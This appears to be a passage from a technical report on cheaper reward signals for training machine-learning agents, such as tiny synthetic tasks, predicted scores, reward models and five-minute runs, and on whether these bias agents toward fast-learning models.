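With $p = 0.1$, model B gets an estimate of 0.70 nine times out of ten and −3.80 otherwise, which averages 0.25. Model A gets 0.55 or −1.70 with the same probabilities, which averages 0.325. The method removes the bias but adds so much noise that it takes about 1,600 runs of each model before the gap of 0.075 is twice its standard error, while two full runs would show which model is better with far less compute.

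Forecasting the improvement reduces the noise. The estimate then includes the forecast for every run, and the random draw only corrects the forecast's errors. If the forecast is 0.34 for both models, halfway between the true improvements, about 160 runs of each are enough. These calculations are new, and none of the experiments above tested the method. Even with a forecast, the method is a poor way to choose between two models. It is better suited to averaging over thousands of different runs, as in training an agent, where errors in individual scores can cancel out.

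## Cheaper rewards used to train agents

Researchers reduce the execution time needed to compute an agent's rewards by stopping training runs early, shrinking the tasks, using a language model to predict the results, or training a separate model to compare programs. All of these methods can change which programs earn the highest reward, and therefore which programs the agent learns to write.

### Training on tiny datasets

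Zhou and colleagues traced long execution times mainly to the size of the data. The 60 MLE-bench competitions they started from average about 4.09 million examples, whereas the artificial tasks they built from these competitions have between 50 and 200 each. Taking small samples of the original data would have been simpler, but it would have made the scores no longer comparable with the human leaderboards and left the agent with only 60 tasks to learn from.

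Four prompted language models build each task. The first takes the structure of a real competition, such as the type of data and the number of categories, and applies it to a new subject. It also adds a difficulty, such as blurred images, and makes up a rule that determines the right answers. The second writes a program that generates the data and trains several baseline models, whose scores become the medal thresholds. The third writes the grading program, and the fourth writes the task description.

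In one example, a competition on identifying animals in photographs became a task on classifying road damage filmed from a moving vehicle. The new task has 147 artificial images, and the correct label depends on measurable properties such as contrast and the share of pixels that lie on an edge.

Programs written by Gemini 2.5 Flash took 196 seconds on average for the original competitions and 14 seconds for the artificial ones. Zhou and colleagues then tested the trained agents on the 22 full-size competitions of MLE-bench Lite, where each program could run for four hours instead of 90 seconds. The table gives the number of competitions in which each agent won a medal, worked out from the published percentages:

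| Agent | Scaffold | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | ReAct | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen3-14B | ReAct | 4 | 5 |
| Qwen3-14B | AIDE | 6 | 7 |
| Qwen3-14B | AIRA | 2 | 5 |
| Qwen3-30B | ReAct | 3 | 6 |
| Qwen3-30B | AIDE | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen3-30B | AIRA | 4 | 6 |

The agents trained only with ReAct, a scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and running code. The gains mostly carried over to full-size tasks and other scaffolds, though a difference of one competition could easily be due to chance.

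On 62 further competitions from MLE-Dojo, the share of valid submissions and the average leaderboard score both rose in all four comparisons, the score by 0.1 to 9.4 points out of 100. If that average counts invalid submissions as zero, then by this report's calculation the average score of valid submissions rose in only one comparison and fell in the other three. The agents' programs didn't necessarily get worse, because the newly valid submissions may come from harder competitions. But the result suggests that much of what carried over was reliability in producing valid submissions rather than skill at building stronger models.

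### What a tiny task favours

With 150 examples, a simple model will often beat a large network trained from scratch, because the network has little to learn from. On the full data, the large network can do better. Artificial data may add to the simple model's advantage on small tasks. If the share of edge pixels determines the amount of road damage in artificial images, a basic classifier given that share should do well, but real photographs rarely follow such a rule. Fine-tuning a pretrained network can still work with few examples, so tiny tasks don't rule out every ambitious method.

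All of this is plausible, but Zhou and colleagues don't report which kinds of models the trained agents chose or how long their programs ran.

Training ignores any attempt in which a program exceeds 90 seconds, which could also favour fast programs because the agent never learns from slow ones. An attempt can include up to 20 programs. If each has a 5% chance of exceeding the limit, training would ignore about 64% of 20-program attempts, but none from an agent whose programs all finish in time.

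This reward discourages ambitious programs less than the one in the pizza experiment. An attempt earns 0.1 for correct formatting, 0.3 for a valid file, 0.1 for beating the median threshold, 0.2 each for reaching bronze and silver, and 0.1 for gold. A program that always reaches bronze earns 0.7, while one that reaches gold earns 1.0 when it works and 0.1 when it fails. The gold program can fail a third of the time before its average reward falls below the bronze program's, compared with less than 0.5% of the time in the earlier pizza examples. However, a stronger program earns nothing extra if its score falls between the same two thresholds as a simpler program's.

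Zhou and colleagues also tried rewarding agents only for correct formatting and gold-medal scores. With this reward, the 30-billion-parameter agent using ReAct won medals in three competitions instead of six, probably because it reached gold-medal scores too rarely to learn from them.

### Predicting the result instead of running the program

In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) replaced most program runs with predictions from a world model, which is a model that predicts how an environment will respond to an action. (This is a different team from the one that ran the pizza experiment.) Their world model is an ordinary language model that reads the task description and the agent's code and predicts the score.

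The predictor is the same model the agent started from, Qwen3.5 with four or nine billion parameters, and it receives no further training. It makes eight separate checks, seven for failures, such as a missing package, a wrong column name or a run that would exceed the 1,200-second limit, and one for the quality of the solution. A failed check caps the predicted score, and otherwise the quality check determines it.

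For about 10% of the groups of attempts, the system also runs the programs. These runs provide pairs of predicted and real scores, which the system uses to correct the other predictions. It fits a function $\hat{f}$ that maps predicted scores $\hat{r}_j$ to real scores $r_j$:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_{f}\sum_{j}\left(f(\hat{r}_j) - r_j\right)^2$$

The function must never decrease, so the higher of two predictions can't get the lower corrected score. When the predictions are inaccurate, a second correction gives groups with real scores up to four times the weight of other groups.

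The agents trained on 45 small Kaggle competitions, including the pizza task. The table shows their average percentile on the human leaderboards of 14 larger competitions that they hadn't trained on:

| Rewards in training | 4B agent | GPU-hours | 9B agent | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.3 | – | 9.6 | – |
| All real | 15.2 | 883 | 18.8 | 1,174 |
| All predicted | 12.9 | 269 | 16.1 | 330 |
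| Mostly predicted, corrected | 16.4 | 286 | 21.6 | 349 |

Training on predicted rewards alone produced more than two thirds of the gain from real scores, with less than a third of the compute. A mixture of real and predicted rewards did worse than real execution without corrections, but with them it did better by one to three points on average. That lead may be chance, because the researchers give no margins of error and their proof shows only that the corrected version should approach the same optimum as real execution.

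### How good the predictions were

Yang, Sarwar and colleagues don't report how often the predictor was right. The closest figure they give is from one run, in which the squared error of the predictions after the initial phase of training was about as large as the spread of the real scores among attempts at the same task. If "spread" means variance, predicting the task's average score for every attempt would have been about as accurate.

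The predictions may still be more useful than this ratio suggests. Training compares attempts at the same task, so an error that affects all of them equally cancels out. An agent could also learn a lot from a predictor that spots crashes but can't tell a good model from a mediocre one, especially at the start, when many programs fail. Seven of the eight checks concern failures, so the agent may have learned mostly to avoid them.

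Predicted rewards remove one source of bias toward speed. A program that would run for 15 minutes gets its predicted score as quickly as one that would run for a second, so it can't be left out of the batch for being slow. The predictor also checks running time, but its instructions are to fail a program only when the error is certain, so some programs that would time out may get a good score.

The language model that checks quality may score elaborate methods too high because they resemble winning Kaggle solutions, or too low because it can't predict from the code how much a long training run would help.

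If the predictor underrates slow programs, the correction can't fix this. Suppose a fast program has a real score of 0.50 and a predicted score of 0.50, and a slow one has a real score of 0.70 but a predicted score of 0.40. Any non-decreasing function of the predicted score still ranks the slow program no higher than the fast one. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that the systematic error depends only on a program's real score, not on the kind of program.

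The researchers could check this assumption without further training, because the runs with real scores also have running times. They could compare the prediction errors for slow and fast programs that have the same real score, but they don't report such a comparison.

The prompt makes any learned preference for simple solutions harder to detect, because it tells every agent to start with a simple solution that is sure to run, then change one thing at a time over at most four turns, and to keep the code efficient. These instructions would also push an agent trained on real scores toward simple programs.

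### Reward models trained on past scores

A reward model learns to score programs from examples instead of relying on a prompt. The Stanford student project that repeated part of the pizza experiment trained one on pairs of Kaggle solutions to the same competition, where one solution had done better than the other. A standard formula turns the model's scores for two programs, $R_a$ and $R_b$, into the probability that $a$ is better:

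$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_a - R_b)}}$$

Training adjusts the model to give high probability to the results that occurred. On 3,714 new pairs of Kaggle solutions, the model picked the better solution 62.9% of the time, with 72.3% accuracy on the easy pairs and 55.4% on the hard ones.

This skill didn't carry over to the agent's own programs. On 512 pairs of them, the reward model was right 52.1% of the time, indistinguishable from guessing, and none of the programs it placed in the top tenth belonged there. The agent's programs were often near-copies of each other with small differences in score, whereas people's Kaggle solutions vary much more.

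Retraining on another 512 pairs of the agent's programs raised the accuracy to 69.3%. Of the programs the model then ranked in the top tenth, 57% were actually in the top tenth. This may overstate how well the model would judge new programs, because the student split the data by pairs, so the same program or a near-copy could appear in both halves.

The student also tried to train an agent with the retrained model, but the runs kept running out of memory. There are therefore no results on whether the model's rewards improve an agent, or on which programs such an agent would write.

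A reward model of this kind has no built-in bias toward fast learners, because its examples come from finished programs with real scores. Retraining it on the agent's own programs could introduce that bias. If the agent has settled on logistic regression, the pairs of programs used for retraining differ only in minor details. The reward model then learns to compare those details, and its score for a large neural network would be little more than a guess. If the system used that score without running the program, nobody would notice the mistake. Running a few of the programs that differ most from the usual ones would help, even if the reward model gives them low scores.

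### Five-minute training runs

In 2026, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a system in which a coding agent improves the training of a small language model. The agent edits the training script and runs it for five minutes, and the system keeps the change if the model's loss on held-out text falls. Every run takes the same time, so finishing early brings no advantage. The changes kept are those that help the model learn more in five minutes on the machine in use.

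A fixed training time can favour small models, which get through more updates. A small model would be a sensible choice for a five-minute run unless the user wanted the best model after a longer one. According to *I Trained a Model Using Karpathy's Autoresearch*, a blog post by one user, improvements found on small models carry over to larger ones, so agents can experiment with little compute and then test the most promising ideas on gradually larger models.

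Karpathy let an agent work for two days on nanochat, his code for training a small chatbot. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together cut the training time of a larger model by 11% (Fortune, 2026). The experiments used a 12-layer model and the larger model had 24 layers, according to the blog post *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (gu-log, 2026). The time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. A second round of changes brought it down to 1.65 hours, a total reduction of 18%, according to the blog of Apidog, a software company.

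These figures are good evidence that changes found in runs of a few minutes can help in runs of nearly two hours, but weaker evidence that short runs find the best changes for long training. The target for the larger model was to reach a fixed level quickly, so fast learning counted in both the search and the final test. The final test also covered only the changes that the search had kept, so it left out any change that looked bad after a few minutes but would have helped after two hours.

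Short and long training runs may work best with different batch sizes (the amount of text the model processes before each update). Garry's List, an online publication, lists the changes that autoresearch kept in a series of 83 experiments. One of the first was to halve the batch from about 524,000 to 262,000 tokens, which allowed more updates within five minutes. A month earlier, nanochat's full-length training had become about 5% faster after the batch was increased from 0.5 million to 1 million tokens. Run length may explain the difference, but model size and the number of GPUs also varied, and nobody tested these factors separately.

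Autoresearch uses scores from five-minute runs to select which edits to keep, but it doesn't update the agent's parameters, so the agent starts the next project with the same habits. If researchers used those scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, the agent could learn to prefer models that learn quickly, even on projects without a five-minute limit.

Agents that search through many programs face a similar risk when they rely on quick judgements. *KompeteAI* (2025), for example, describes a system for Kaggle-style tasks that arranges candidate programs in a tree, extends and merges the branches, and uses a scoring model to speed up evaluation. When a search of this kind drops a program that starts slowly, it also loses every later program that would have built on it, so an early misjudgement can do more harm than it would in a single comparison.

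### How to test for a learned preference

None of the studies in this section tests whether a reward that takes less compute teaches an agent to prefer models that learn fast. A test would need two agents that start from the same language model, train on the same tasks and receive the same number of rewards. One agent would get its rewards from short runs and the other from full runs. Researchers would then give both agents new tasks, with the full running time stated in the prompt, and run all their programs to the end.

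The tasks should include some where a model that improves slowly at first ends up far ahead, and some where a model that learns quickly does. Otherwise an agent that always chose the slowest method could look better than it is. In the earlier example of crossing curves, model A led after two passes over the data and model B led after 20. If the agent trained on short runs kept writing model A for a task with time for 20 passes, and the other agent wrote model B, then training on short runs would have given the first agent a preference that makes its work worse.

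Scoring the programs after a short run as well would help to explain any difference between the agents. If each agent did best at the length it trained on, they would have learned different preferences. If the agent trained on full runs did better at both lengths, the agent trained on short runs may just have learned less, for instance because its scores were noisier.

The same design works if tiny datasets or predicted scores replace the short runs. Training an agent on full runs takes the most compute, but Yang, Sarwar and colleagues did this for their four-billion-parameter agent in 883 GPU-hours, allowing each program up to 20 minutes.
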